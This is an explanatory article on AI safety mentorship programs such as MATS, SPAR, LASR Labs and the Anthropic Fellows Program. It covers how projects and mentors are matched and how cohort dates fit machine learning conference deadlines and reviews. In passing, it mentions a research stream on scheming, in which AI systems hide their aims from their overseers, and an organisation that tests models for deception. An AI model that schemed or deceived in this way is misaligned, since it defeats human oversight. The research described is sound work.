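# Turning AI Safety Mentorship-Program Projects into Conference Papers

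## What are AI safety mentorship programs, and what counts as a conference paper?

AI safety is a field that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable ones. Much of its technical work is ordinary machine learning research, in which researchers train and test language models, study their internal workings and try out safeguards. AI safety mentorship programs bring new people into this work. Each program admits a group for a few months, gives its members a research project and an experienced researcher to supervise it, and expects some result at the end. The hoped-for result is often a paper at a machine learning conference.

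This type of program, called a cohort program, runs for a fixed period, and its participants are usually called fellows (SPAR uses "mentee", and older MATS documents use "scholar"). Mentors usually supervise fellows alongside a job at an AI company, a nonprofit or a university, so contact is limited. MATS, which has offices in Berkeley and London, tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, with messages in between. It also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly to help with planning and clear obstacles, but do not set the scientific direction. Several programs also offer selected fellows an extension phase, which is a further funded period.

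Organizations usually run these programs to address a shortage of people working on AI safety. MATS calls itself a nonprofit for solving the "talent pipeline bottleneck" in security and in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a similar reason when it announced a pilot of its Fellows Program. It wrote that many capable engineers and researchers wanted to move into safety but were unsure how, and that it had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year. Both organizations are recruiting, and neither gives a count of unfilled posts, so their statements are weak evidence of how large the shortage is, though decent evidence of what the organizers believe.

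In spring 2023, the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) ran the first round of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), taking the name and much of the material from a Stanford group. BASIS (2023) explained that university groups had a standard introductory course for beginners but no equally common next step for technically strong students who wanted to go further. Groups that ran their own small research programs tended to have too few organizers and project supervisors. BASIS proposed a shared program with one administration and applicants from many universities. Mentors would not need to be senior, so a graduate student with a project ready to build could lead a team of undergraduates.

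That first round had 12 researchers as mentors and 38 participants. By spring 2026 SPAR was offering more than 130 projects, about 50% more than in the previous round, and it reported no change in its bar for admitting mentors. So however large the shortage is, many working researchers are willing to supervise. Mentors get help with ideas they would otherwise have to put off, and some practice in managing people.

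The programs have few formal entry requirements, although places are competitive. Anthropic does not require a doctorate, machine learning experience or earlier papers, and it reports successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. LASR Labs, a London program, has taken current undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and PhDs in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety. ERA, in Cambridge in the UK, formally requires only that applicants be at least 18, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. A "newcomer" is therefore someone new to safety research, who often has experience in other research or engineering. This experience matters for papers because a physicist who has already published has less to learn in three months than a second-year student does.

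The programs also share mentors and alumni, so adding up their totals would count some people twice. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Nina Panickssery was a fellow in 2023, joined Anthropic afterwards and has since mentored cohorts at both SPAR and MATS. Naci Cankaya did a project at SPAR and another at MATS. Anthropic staff run a stream at MATS. The Astra Fellowship is a program at the Constellation research center in Berkeley, and some of its mentors take part through their own employers' fellowships, according to the mentor list in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*.

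### The main programs

The table shows each program's most recent round with published terms. A dash means the program's announcement gives no cohort size.

| Program | Length | Time | Place | Cohort size | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS (winter 2027) | 12 weeks | Full-time | Berkeley, London | 98 (summer 2025) | Research plan midway; presentation at a closing symposium |
| SPAR (spring 2026) | 3 months | Part-time, 5–20 hours a week | Remote | Over 200 expected (fall 2025) | Project work, with a closing Demo Day |
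| LASR Labs (winter 2027) | 13 weeks | Full-time | London | Teams of 3–4; no total | A submitted paper |
| Anthropic Fellows (January 2027) | 4 months | Full-time | London, Berkeley, or remote in the US, UK or Canada | 10–15 in the pilot; over 200 in all since early 2025 | A public output, such as a paper |
| Pivotal (Q3 2026) | 9 weeks | Full-time | London | About 25 | Typically a paper or policy brief |
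| ERA (winter 2027) | 10 weeks | Full-time | Cambridge, UK | – | A completed research project |
| Constellation's Astra (September 2026) | 5 months | Full-time | Berkeley | – | A research project |

Program lengths change from round to round. The Anthropic pilot ran for six months, and Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. The current program runs for four months and aims at "public outputs, like a paper". The looser aim suits the shorter term, though Anthropic does not connect the two. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* says the January 2027 cohort will also run for four months, and lists tracks in machine learning systems and reinforcement learning as well as in safety and security.

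MATS, by contrast, has lengthened its program from ten weeks for the summer 2025 and autumn 2026 cohorts to twelve for the winter 2027 cohort. Astra has lengthened its main program too. Its January 2026 round was scheduled to run for about three months, followed by a three-month extension, whereas Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists a single run from September 2026 to February 2027.

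Programs of similar length can offer very different amounts of research time. At 40 hours a week, a MATS fellow has 480 hours and an Anthropic fellow nearly 700. A SPAR mentee has about 65 hours on the lightest commitment and about 260 on the heaviest, over a similar number of weeks. LASR participants spend the first week choosing projects, then work in teams of three or four for twelve weeks, which gives each team between 1,400 and 1,900 hours for a single paper. Judged by hours, LASR's format is the best suited to producing a paper, and LASR is also the only program in the table that requires one.

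Elsewhere the output depends on the project. SPAR's spring 2026 list had about 45 projects in policy and governance, a third of the total, and few of those would naturally lead to a machine learning conference paper. Two of MATS's seven tracks are Policy & Governance and Founding & Field-Building, the latter for people who want to start organizations. AI Safety Camp is a three-month online program in which teams form around projects chosen in advance. Its 2026 round included a plan for a YouTube channel of short videos. The share of a program's fellows with conference papers therefore depends partly on what fraction of them ran machine learning experiments.

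### Where machine learning publishes

The three large annual machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each covers the whole field, with safety as one topic among many, and receives thousands of submissions. Smaller conferences cover particular areas. For instance, Panickssery's MATS project on steering a language model's behavior won an award at ACL, the main conference for research on language processing.

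In machine learning, a conference paper is a full publication. Reviewers read the whole paper, and the accepted version goes into permanent proceedings. In most other sciences, people go to a conference to talk about work that a journal will publish later. The main reason for the difference is speed. A journal can ask for revisions several times with no set end, while a conference sets a date in advance for accepting or rejecting every paper. This matters a lot for experiments on language models, because the models may be out of date before a slow journal answers. The other reason is habit. Employers and doctoral programs treat papers at these conferences as evidence of ability, so researchers send their best work there, which keeps the conferences' standing high.

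The field also has journals, such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which takes submissions all year. Its reviewers judge a paper mainly on whether the evidence supports the claims, and less on how important the result is. A fellow whose project doesn't line up with a conference deadline can submit there, though many employers consider it less prestigious than the big three conferences.

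LASR tells its teams to submit their work as a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper. These receive very different levels of scrutiny, so the word "paper" means little unless you know which kind it is.

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the server arXiv, without peer review. arXiv's moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but not whether it is correct. A first-time author may need an endorsement from an established one, which a mentor can often supply. The paper normally appears within days. Other researchers can then read and cite it immediately, and many never wait for the reviewed version because the field moves so quickly. A preprint's value as a credential depends on readers' own judgment of the work, because no reviewers have approved it.

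A workshop paper goes to a smaller event, typically one day long, that runs alongside a conference and focuses on one subject, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The workshop has its own organizers and reviewers. Papers tend to be shorter, reviews briefer and decisions quicker, often within weeks, and authors seldom get a chance to reply before the decision. Getting accepted is easier than at the conference itself. Most workshops are also "non-archival", which means that the paper does not count as a formal publication and its authors may submit the same work to a main conference later. This makes a workshop a useful intermediate step for newcomers, who get a deadline, some outside criticism and an audience of specialists.

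A main-track paper is one that the conference accepts into its central program after full peer review. The decision usually comes several months after submission, and the presentation is later. Main-track papers are the ones that matter in hiring, and researchers normally mean one of these when they say someone has "a NeurIPS paper". Some conferences also run parallel tracks for datasets and benchmarks or for position papers, with comparably rigorous review. A safety project that builds a new test for models may fit better in a datasets and benchmarks track.

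Programs do not always distinguish workshop papers from main-track papers when they advertise. ERA writes that many alumni have published in "top journals and conferences such as NeurIPS", which could include four-page workshop papers as well as main-track ones. LASR is more careful and lists its papers at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML workshops separately from those at the main NeurIPS conference. Readers can't tell a paper's track from the conference name alone.

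### The stages of a main-track paper

A main-track submission goes through mostly the same stages at all three conferences, though the details differ and the rules change from year to year.

Submission begins some days before the main deadline, when authors register a title, a one-paragraph abstract, the subject areas and the list of authors, which the conference uses to find suitable reviewers. The results can still change after this, but the list of authors often can't, or only within narrow limits, so a team has to decide early who has contributed enough to be on it. Conferences also increasingly require authors to review other people's submissions, and in a team of newcomers the mentor tends to do this.

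The full paper follows, with eight to ten pages of main text plus references and appendices. It omits the authors' names because reviewers are not supposed to know whose work they are judging. Authors may still post a preprint under their own names, so the anonymity is imperfect. Organizers can reject a paper without review if it breaks the rules on length or anonymity. Authors also may not have the same paper under review at another conference or journal at the same time, so they must wait for a decision or withdraw it before submitting it elsewhere.

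Typically, three or more researchers then review the paper independently. They write comments, score qualities such as soundness and contribution, and rate their own confidence. An area chair, a more senior researcher, oversees the reviews for a batch of papers. ICLR posts submissions and reviews on a public website during the review process, so a weak submission there leaves a visible record.

The discussion period, also called the rebuttal, gives authors a short time, often a week or two, to answer reviewers. Reviewers ask for missing comparisons, question whether an effect would hold on other models, or misread something that the authors then have to explain. A good answer frequently requires new experiments at short notice, which take computing power and people who are free to run them. ICLR lets authors upload a revised paper during this period, while NeurIPS has generally confined them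 to written replies. Reviewers may then raise or lower their scores. This period can be especially difficult for a paper from a cohort program, since the fellows may have moved on to other work by the time the reviews arrive.

The area chair then weighs the reviews and replies and recommends a decision, and more senior chairs check the recommendations against one another. Scores inform the decision but don't determine it. Unlike a journal, the conference has no "revise and resubmit" option, so it either accepts or rejects the paper. Researchers can improve a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference, where new reviewers assess it afresh and may disagree with the previous ones.

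After a paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final version, called the camera-ready. They put their names back and make the changes they promised during the review discussion, usually with an extra page to fit them. This version appears in the proceedings, and later work should cite it.

The last step is presenting the paper at the conference. Most accepted papers go in a poster session, where an author stands beside a printed summary for an hour or two and answers questions. A small minority get a talk, which counts as a distinction, and LASR mentions one among its papers at NeurIPS 2025. The conferences expect at least one author to register and present, so someone needs the money and time to travel, often long after the program has ended.

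## How are fellows, mentors and projects matched?

Four programs that describe their procedures publicly bring together fellows, mentors and research questions in different orders. MATS pairs fellows with mentors first, and most pairs settle on a question afterwards. Anthropic and LASR Labs admit fellows first and then show them a set of projects. SPAR's mentors write their projects before anyone applies. The order affects who owns the question and how many weeks are left to answer it.

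| Program | Who frames the question | Who decides the match | Program time spent on matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Mentor and fellow together in most streams, the mentor alone in some | Mentors and applicants rank each other | None, though scoping takes some of the early weeks |
| Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic researchers, with changes by the fellow | Fellows choose among pitched projects | Not stated; about 1 week of 10 in Anthropic's stream at MATS |
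| LASR Labs | Mostly the supervisor | LASR forms teams from participants' preferences | 1 week of 13 |
| SPAR | The mentor | The mentor picks from the applicants | None |

### Mentor first, question later

MATS divides its tracks into streams, each with one or more mentors who share a research agenda. Applicants for winter 2027 began with a general application that included a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced in the empirical track then took one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a three-to-five-hour coding test, before they could apply to particular streams and rank them. Mentors have October and early November to read the applications to their streams, interview applicants or set them work tests, and rank the ones they want. If several streams want the same applicant, MATS uses both sides' rankings to decide on a single offer, according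 to its *Frequently asked questions*. Offers go out by mid-November for a January 19 start, which gives fellows about two months to read up on their mentor's work.

Mentors choose only from people whom MATS has already screened. Summer 2026 was the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of stream by stream. According to *Stream–applicant matching*, MATS's analysis of that round, a language model filtered out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum bar, and MATS used model-graded rubrics to score the rest. In the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how closely an applicant's experience fitted the streams they wanted. An applicant with top marks in all three areas and a "distant" background would therefore get 80% of the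 maximum. MATS has few formal requirements, but this formula favors people who have already done similar research, who can probably write a paper fastest.

About 2,200 people applied in that round, 1,059 reached the stage where streams rank applicants, and 108 accepted an offer. Forty of the 108 joined their first-choice stream, and 66 joined one of their top three. Another 18 joined a stream that wasn't on their list, often because they hadn't submitted a list. Excluding those 18, 44% got their first choice and 73% got one of their top three. Most fellows therefore work on an agenda they asked for, although 24 got their fourth choice or lower.

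The pair still has to find a specific question within the agenda. MATS (2026) tells applicants that fellows typically scope the project with their mentor during the early weeks, which often means rethinking an initial idea. How much say the fellow gets depends on the mentor, as MATS's descriptions of its autumn 2026 streams show. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. In a stream on scheming, in which AI systems hide their aims from their overseers, the mentors set the broad direction but warn that the exact project may still be unclear when fellows arrive. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that does mathematical research on neural networks, mentor and fellow weigh ARC's goals against the fellow's preferences. One biosecurity mentor lets fellows pick their own project, with his agreement, and try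 out several in the first week.

These differences affect how much time a fellow has for a paper. A fellow who settles on a question only when the research plan is due, midway through the program, has five or six weeks left for experiments and writing, whereas a fellow with an assigned project can start experiments in the first week. Assigned projects are a safer way to produce a paper quickly, but fellows who have only worked on assigned questions get less practice at choosing their own. Most fellows at ARC work on more than one project, which is reasonable for exploratory theory but leaves less time for any single paper.

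### Choosing from a set of pitched projects

In the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas to fellows, who choose one and shape it with their mentor, according to Anthropic. Staff narrow down the ideas before fellows see them. In a job advertisement for someone to help run the program, Anthropic lists collecting researchers' proposals, asking for feedback on them and coordinating the selection of the best. The same person matches fellows with projects and mentors by skills and interests, so a fellow's choice presumably matters but isn't final.

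MATS describes a similar procedure in more detail for Anthropic's stream. Mentors pitch projects in an opening session, and fellows may pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try projects and look for problems before they submit preferences. Each fellow has an assigned project from the second week. Whoever pitched the project becomes the primary mentor and makes the main decisions at key milestones, and other researchers can join as co-mentors.

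That week is a tenth of the ten-week autumn program and would be about 6% of a four-month one. Anthropic's announcement for its own program does not specify how long selection takes. For the first cohort, Anthropic planned project selection and mentor matching for March 2025, with onboarding mid-month.

The trial week is probably worth the time. A fellow who discovers on day four that an experiment needs too much computing power, or that the effect isn't there, can take a different project and still have nine weeks. The same discovery in week six could mean no paper. According to Anthropic's 2026 advertisement, fellows in its program work mainly with outside tools such as open-source models and public interfaces, so their papers are less likely to depend on confidential systems and other researchers can check the results more easily.

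LASR also shows projects to people after admitting them. It selects participants through a skills assessment and an interview. It had not yet announced the winter 2027 supervisors when it invited applications, so applicants could not choose the program for a particular mentor. In a preliminary "week 0", participants study and criticize a handful of projects with help from LASR staff, then state their preferences, and LASR puts them into teams. LASR Labs justifies the week by arguing that choosing a question is itself a research decision, since two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter.

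LASR participants judge projects but seem to have little part in writing them. In LASR Labs' spring 2025 recruitment post, a former participant praised the staff for finding mentors with "well-scoped projects". A testimonial in an advertisement is weak evidence of quality, but this one suggests that supervisors arrive with a question largely worked out. Three or four people must also agree to share one question, which leaves less room for individual preferences than a one-to-one pairing does.

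Because every LASR team has to submit a paper, the staff have good reason to exclude projects that could not produce one. One weakness of the procedure is that participants spend week 0 learning about and assessing projects, apparently with little time for experiments. A team may therefore hit its first technical obstacle only after committing to a project. Anthropic's stream at MATS would have given it a chance to switch at that point.

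### Applying to a posted project

SPAR does nearly all of its matching before the research period. For spring 2026, mentors submitted proposals between November 5 and December 5, and SPAR announced its decisions on December 15. Mentees could apply from December 17 to January 14 and heard back in the first week of February. Research began on February 16, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*.

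SPAR screens project proposals but lets mentors choose their mentees. A project must fit into three months of part-time work, and the mentor must explain how it could reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Senior graduate students, academics and professionals at AI labs can propose anything within SPAR's focus areas, while junior graduate students and MATS fellows must stay close to their existing research. Mentees apply to work on a research question the mentor has already set. Mentors can write the application questions, accept as many mentees as they want, and reject everyone if nobody fits.

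This saves time, which matters because some of SPAR's mentees work only five hours a week. It also lets a mentor recruit for the exact skill a project lacks. SPAR's *Advice for applying* warns that mentors often want something very specific, such as experience with one programming language or with fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and that brilliant applicants may be turned down for this reason. A team is more likely to finish a paper if someone on it can already do the hardest part.

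The drawback is that other researchers could publish the same result before a project starts. A mentor who proposed a project in early November had to wait more than three months for work to begin. SPAR also has no equivalent of Anthropic's trial week, so mentees commit to a project based on a written description, and they and their mentors find out during the research period whether it works.

Applications are spread very unevenly across projects. In fall 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. SPAR also reports that 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Applying to more projects gives people more chances, but those who do so may also be keener or better prepared. Mentors with a famous employer can choose from hundreds of applicants, while a lesser-known mentor may have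 to take whoever applies or cancel the project.

Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, has since reported 6,000 applications in the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 mentees. More of the applications are now lower quality, and Kairos has had to automate much of its screening across its programs. So even where mentors formally choose their own mentees, staff and software increasingly influence whom they consider.

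### Where mentors work, and what they give and get

MATS mentors have come from AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, the think tank RAND, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. In spring 2026, SPAR had mentors from many of the same kinds of employer and from universities including Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and MIT.

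LASR depends more on government and company researchers in London. LASR Labs names nine current and former supervisors for recent rounds. Three work at UK AISI, and three are affiliated with Google DeepMind, one of whom is also affiliated with the nonprofit FAR.AI. The other three are from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, Arcadia Impact, and the University of Cambridge jointly with Anthropic. The mentors in the Anthropic Fellows Program are Anthropic's own researchers.

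SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week. Its call for fall 2025 mentors gave a range of 2 to 15 hours, depending on how many mentees they took on and how closely they wanted to supervise. Kairos' job advertisement *Head of SPAR* lists more than 130 mentors and more than 400 mentees per round, or about three mentees per mentor. With three mentees, a mentor who works 2 to 10 hours a week has between 40 minutes and just over three hours for each.

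MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows in summer 2026. It advertises an hour of meetings a week, but the time varies by mentor. One biosecurity stream offers 30 to 60 minutes by default, while another mentor plans two half-hour meetings a week and says he will not debug code. At ARC, two or three hours a week is not unusual. These figures exclude messages between meetings.

A mentor with an hour or two a week can steer a project and catch serious mistakes but cannot run the experiments. A poor research question is also hard to fix later in weekly calls, so the mentor may contribute most at the start, by proposing a question that a newcomer can answer in the time available and that reviewers will find interesting.

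MATS does not pay its mentors, according to its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, but it pays its fellows $1,600 a week. SPAR probably does not pay mentors, since Kairos says it is considering stipends for them. Anthropic's mentors already draw an Anthropic salary, and neither Anthropic nor LASR mentions extra pay for supervising in its announcements.

Mentors' rewards are mostly indirect. They get help with their research and, usually, co-authorship of any paper and an extended chance to assess someone they might hire. SPAR says that many mentors invite mentees back for further projects or recruit them to their teams. SPAR projects can also apply for grants of up to $30,000 for research costs such as computing.

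Only some of these rewards depend on publication. A university mentor has a strong interest in a conference paper because publications count towards an academic career. A company researcher who wants to know whether a technique works may be satisfied with a preprint or a short internal write-up. One who is mainly looking for a colleague learns a lot about the fellow even from a failed project. Mentors at AI companies may also need their employer's approval to publish a paper.

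### Mentors as the main client

When someone suggested that MATS admit some applicants at random to measure the program's effect, Kidd replied that "Mentors, not fellows, are MATS' main client." He objected that the best mentors will only work with the best applicants, and that MATS can't make a mentor accept someone. Trying to do so would upset the mentors, whom the program most needs to keep because, in his view, strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows.

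The public figures are not enough to confirm or refute Kidd's claim. In summer 2025, MATS received applications from 115 prospective mentors and ran the cohort with 57, so it was not short of volunteers. But the claim is about *strong* mentors, and MATS has not published enough for an outsider to judge how many of the 115 were strong.

If Kidd is right, MATS projects have to appeal to mentors before anything else. A fellow with their own idea needs a mentor willing to adopt it. MATS staff can advise a pair that its project is too large for twelve weeks or unlikely to survive peer review, but they would be reluctant to overrule an unpaid mentor who wants to go ahead. A cohort's topics also depend on which mentors volunteered. If many mentors come from companies that build language models, many fellows will study language models, whether or not that is what the field most needs.

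MATS influences projects mainly by choosing the mentors. Kidd says that it picks some mentors in each round for diversity, and that fellows' outcomes and feedback inform later selections. This is slow because a mentor whose projects never produce results will have supervised at least one cohort before MATS can notice. LASR's staff have more direct control, since they select the participants, form the teams and require a paper. But LASR's supervisors have less say over whom they work with, which some MATS mentors might not accept.

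Mentor control also has an advantage for papers. A mentor who came up with the question and needs the answer for their own research has more reason to stay involved after the fellow's stipend ends, and to help answer the reviews, than one who agreed to a fellow's idea as a favor. But the project then also depends on the mentor's continued interest, which may not last if their employer changes priorities.

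### Does the choice of mentor affect whether a paper appears?

There appears to be no published evidence on whether a mentor's employer, seniority or availability affects the chance of producing a paper. None of the four programs seems to have released paper outcomes broken down by mentor. MATS's matching analysis covers only who joined which stream, so it cannot show whether the 24 fellows who got their fourth choice or lower finished fewer papers than the 40 who got their first.

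The organizers seem to think that mentors' experience matters. Kairos plans to hire research managers for SPAR to support newer or less experienced mentors. MATS says that fellows in its Anthropic stream frequently get funding and continued mentorship after the program to complete their projects, and that this usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. MATS doesn't give a number or compare this stream with others, and the extra months may explain more of the result than the mentors working at Anthropic does.

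Even a full table of papers by mentor would be hard to interpret. SPAR tells its applicants that high-profile mentors and prestigious organizations attract larger applicant pools, so these mentors can choose fellows who might have written a paper under any mentor. Comparing mentors by paper count would therefore credit them for their fellows' ability. This would be less of a problem with LASR's data because its staff admit participants and form the teams, though participants' preferences still affect who works with whom. But LASR has only a handful of teams in each round, so it would need many years of results to separate a supervisor's skill from luck.

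## How does a short cohort line up with conference deadlines?

Teams have a fixed number of weeks to work on their projects. Whether that work leads to a conference submission depends partly on when the program starts, because NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML each have only one main-track deadline a year, currently in May, September and January respectively. Some cohorts have a deadline shortly before they end, while others start a few days after one has passed.

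### The conference calendar

The dates below come from NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. ICML has not yet published its full call for papers for 2027, so the table lists its 2026 workshop dates as a guide.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICLR 2027 | ICML 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract due | May 4, 2026 | September 18, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |
| Full paper due | May 6, 2026 | September 25, 2026 | January 22, 2027 |
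| Authors see reviews | July 22 | November 5 | – |
| Authors can reply | July 27 – August 3 | November 5–18 | – |
| Decision | September 24 | December 16 | May 3, 2027 (provisional) |
| Days from full paper to decision | 141 | 82 | 101 |
| Conference | From December 6, 2026 | Late April 2027 | July 31 – August 6, 2027 |
| Suggested workshop submission | August 29, 2026 | February 1, 2027 | April 24 in 2026 |
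| Workshop decisions by | September 29, 2026 | February 26, 2027 | May 15 in 2026 |

Workshop organizers can depart from the suggested submission date, but the last date for decisions is binding.

Main-track deadlines seem to shift by only a few days from year to year. ICLR's was September 24 in 2025 and September 25 in 2026, while ICML's moves from January 28 in 2026 to January 22 in 2027. A program planning a year ahead can therefore be reasonably confident of the month, but not the day. A conference's own pages can also list different dates for the same deadline. In 2026, ICLR's author guidelines listed September 16, while its call for papers listed September 25.

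### Which deadlines each cohort can make

The next table compares seven cohorts with this calendar. Day 0 is the first day of the program. A workshop deadline counts as realistic if a team has had about a month on its chosen project by then, and a main-track deadline if it has had about two months. Those cutoffs are a rough judgment, and a project that needs new data or a lot of computing could take far longer. The NeurIPS 2027 deadline is assumed to fall in early May again.

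| Cohort | Dates | First realistic workshop deadline | First realistic main-track deadline | Main-track decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR spring 2026 | February 16 – May 16 | ICML 2026, day 67 (22 days before the end) | NeurIPS 2026, day 79 (10 days before the end) | 131 days after the end |
| MATS summer 2026 | June 1 – August 21 | NeurIPS 2026, day 89 (8 days after the end) | ICLR 2027, day 116 (35 days after the end) | 117 days after the end |
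| LASR summer 2026 | July 20 – October 16 | NeurIPS 2026, day 40 (48 days before the end) | ICLR 2027, day 67 (21 days before the end) | 61 days after the end |
| Anthropic Fellows, July 2026 | July 20 – about November 20 | NeurIPS 2026, day 40 (about 12 weeks before the end) | ICLR 2027, day 67 (about 8 weeks before the end) | About 4 weeks after the end |
| MATS autumn 2026 | September 28 – December 4 | ICLR 2027, day 126 (59 days after the end) | ICML 2027, day 116 (49 days after the end) | 150 days after the end |
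| LASR winter 2027 | January 11 – April 9 | ICML 2027, probably 2 to 6 weeks after the end | NeurIPS 2027, about 4 weeks after the end | About 5½ months after the end |
| MATS winter 2027 | January 19 – April 10 | ICML 2027, probably 2 to 6 weeks after the end | NeurIPS 2027, about 4 weeks after the end | About 5½ months after the end |

SPAR's spring 2026 round was well timed for conference deadlines. A team could have submitted a short paper to an ICML workshop on April 24 and had a decision by May 15, the day before the round ended. The NeurIPS deadline fell on day 79 of the round. But SPAR is part-time, so each mentee would have worked between about 55 and 225 hours by then. At the lower end, a main-track paper is realistic only if several mentees share the work or the mentor has already done much of it.

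SPAR's previous round was much less convenient. SPAR told prospective mentors that it ran from September 15 to December 20, 2025. The ICLR deadline came nine days after it started, and the ICML deadline came 39 days after it ended. A mentee in that round therefore had to keep working for more than five weeks after the program to reach a main-track deadline.

LASR Labs started its summer 2026 cohort on July 20. The suggested submission date for NeurIPS workshops was day 40, but participants had a week to choose projects, which left 33 days for research. That is enough for a short workshop paper if an experiment works early. By the ICLR deadline, a team of three or four had used 60 of its 81 project days, or about 1,000 to 1,400 hours of work. With that much labor, a main-track paper is a reasonable aim if the team can divide the work.

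The ICLR rules reduce the available time slightly. Authors cannot add anyone to the paper after the abstract deadline, which was day 60 for this cohort. Every author also needs a profile on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions. ICLR says moderating a new profile can take up to two weeks if the person has no institutional email address. Fellows who have left a job or university to join a program may well lack one, so they should register before they have any results.

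LASR's winter 2027 cohort has almost the opposite schedule. The ICML deadline comes on day 11, four days after the teams start work, and the suggested date for ICLR workshops comes ten days later. None of the three big conferences has another main-track deadline before the program ends. A preprint also meets LASR Labs' requirement of a paper, and it looks like the most practical choice for this cohort. An alternative is COLM, a newer conference on language models, which took submissions in late March in 2024 and 2025. That timing would suit LASR's teams if COLM keeps to it.

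Fellows in MATS's recent cohorts can't realistically submit to a big conference's main track during the program itself, because the deadlines fall too early or after it ends. MATS gave only months for summer 2026, June through August, but *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gave exact dates for the stream run by Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. On those dates, the cohort started 26 days after the NeurIPS deadline and ended 35 days before ICLR's. The autumn cohort started three days after ICLR's deadline, and the winter one will start three days before ICML's. For fellows who continue, the remaining weeks before the next deadline are covered by an extension, which MATS says typically begins about two weeks after the main program.

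Anthropic's four-month program fits the conference deadlines more easily. One cohort started on July 20, 2026, the same day as LASR. Another was due in late September or October, according to Built In's trade-press article *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The ICML deadline would come 12 to 17 weeks into that cohort, close to its end. If the following cohort starts in January 2027, as USC Viterbi expects, early May would fall at a similar point. Fellows in both cohorts could finish most of their research before submitting a main-track paper, without needing an extension. The ICML deadline also falls in the later weeks of Constellation's five-month Astra Fellowship.

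### Submission is an early stage of the process

Most of the time between starting a project and publishing it comes after submission, although programs tend to describe submission as the end of a project. A SPAR team that began on February 16, 2026 and submitted to NeurIPS on May 6 had worked for 79 days, about a quarter of the 293 days from the project's start to the conference's opening. The team received its reviews on day 156 and its decision on day 220.

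NeurIPS took 141 days to decide on papers, longer than any of the seven cohorts in the table. Authors spend most of this time waiting, but they still have work to do once the reviews arrive. NeurIPS (2026) told authors in its July newsletter that they could respond to reviews from July 27 to August 3 and include additional results. They had 12 days from the release of the reviews to plan and run experiments and write their responses. By then, SPAR's spring round had been over for more than two months.

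ICLR is faster, and it has shortened its process. Decisions for ICLR 2026 came 120 days after the paper deadline. For 2027, reviews should come after 41 days and decisions after 82. A LASR summer team that submitted on September 25 will see its reviews on November 5, 20 days after the program ends.

Anthropic's July cohort is the only one in the table that can expect to answer main-track reviews during the program. It runs for four months, from July 20 to about November 20, and ICLR's discussion with authors closes on November 18. This works only for fellows who have a finished paper by day 67. Fellows who need the full four months for research will have to submit to ICML in January, about nine weeks after the program ends, and wait until May for a decision.

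The wait also affects how useful a paper is for job applications. A fellow who leaves MATS in April 2027 and submits to NeurIPS in May would probably learn the result in late September. Until then, the fellow can list the paper only as a preprint or as "under review".

### What a rejection costs

All three conferences reject most submissions, so a sensible plan for a cohort paper allows for at least one rejection. If SPAR mentees submitted a paper to NeurIPS on May 6, 2026, and NeurIPS rejected it on September 24, they would have until the next day to submit it to ICLR. ICLR would decide on December 16, seven months after the SPAR round ended.

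If ICLR also rejected the paper, the authors would have 37 days to revise it before ICML's deadline on January 22, 2027. An acceptance on May 3 would come almost a year after the first submission and more than 14 months after the project began. They would present the paper in early August 2027, nearly 18 months after the start of a three-month program.

The ICLR deadline fell one day after NeurIPS announced its decisions, but a prepared team could still have resubmitted a rejected paper. Authors had seen their NeurIPS reviews in July and had 53 days to revise between the end of the discussion period and the ICLR deadline. They had to register an abstract with ICLR by September 18, six days before the NeurIPS decisions. ICLR deletes a paper from the public site if its authors withdraw it before the full-paper deadline, so a team could have registered and then withdrawn if NeurIPS accepted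 the paper. ICLR's ban on parallel submissions has no separate rule for abstracts, so a careful team would have checked with both conferences first.

A simpler option for a team with discouraging reviews was to withdraw from NeurIPS in early August and spend seven weeks improving the paper for ICLR. The team would have given up any remaining chance at NeurIPS, but that's a small loss when scores are uniformly low. If the paper is borderline, it makes more sense to prepare a revision while waiting for the decision.

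A team that was not ready on September 25 would have had to wait 119 days for the ICML deadline. The earliest acceptance would move from December 16 to May 3, a delay of more than four months. This is the main disadvantage of a dispersed team, because a few weeks without revisions can make a paper miss a whole review cycle.

The gap between ICLR decisions and ICML deadlines has grown. In 2026, ICLR announced decisions on January 22, and ICML abstracts were due the next day, with full papers due on January 28. Authors now have more than five weeks, including the winter holidays, which is long enough to add an experiment that reviewers asked for.

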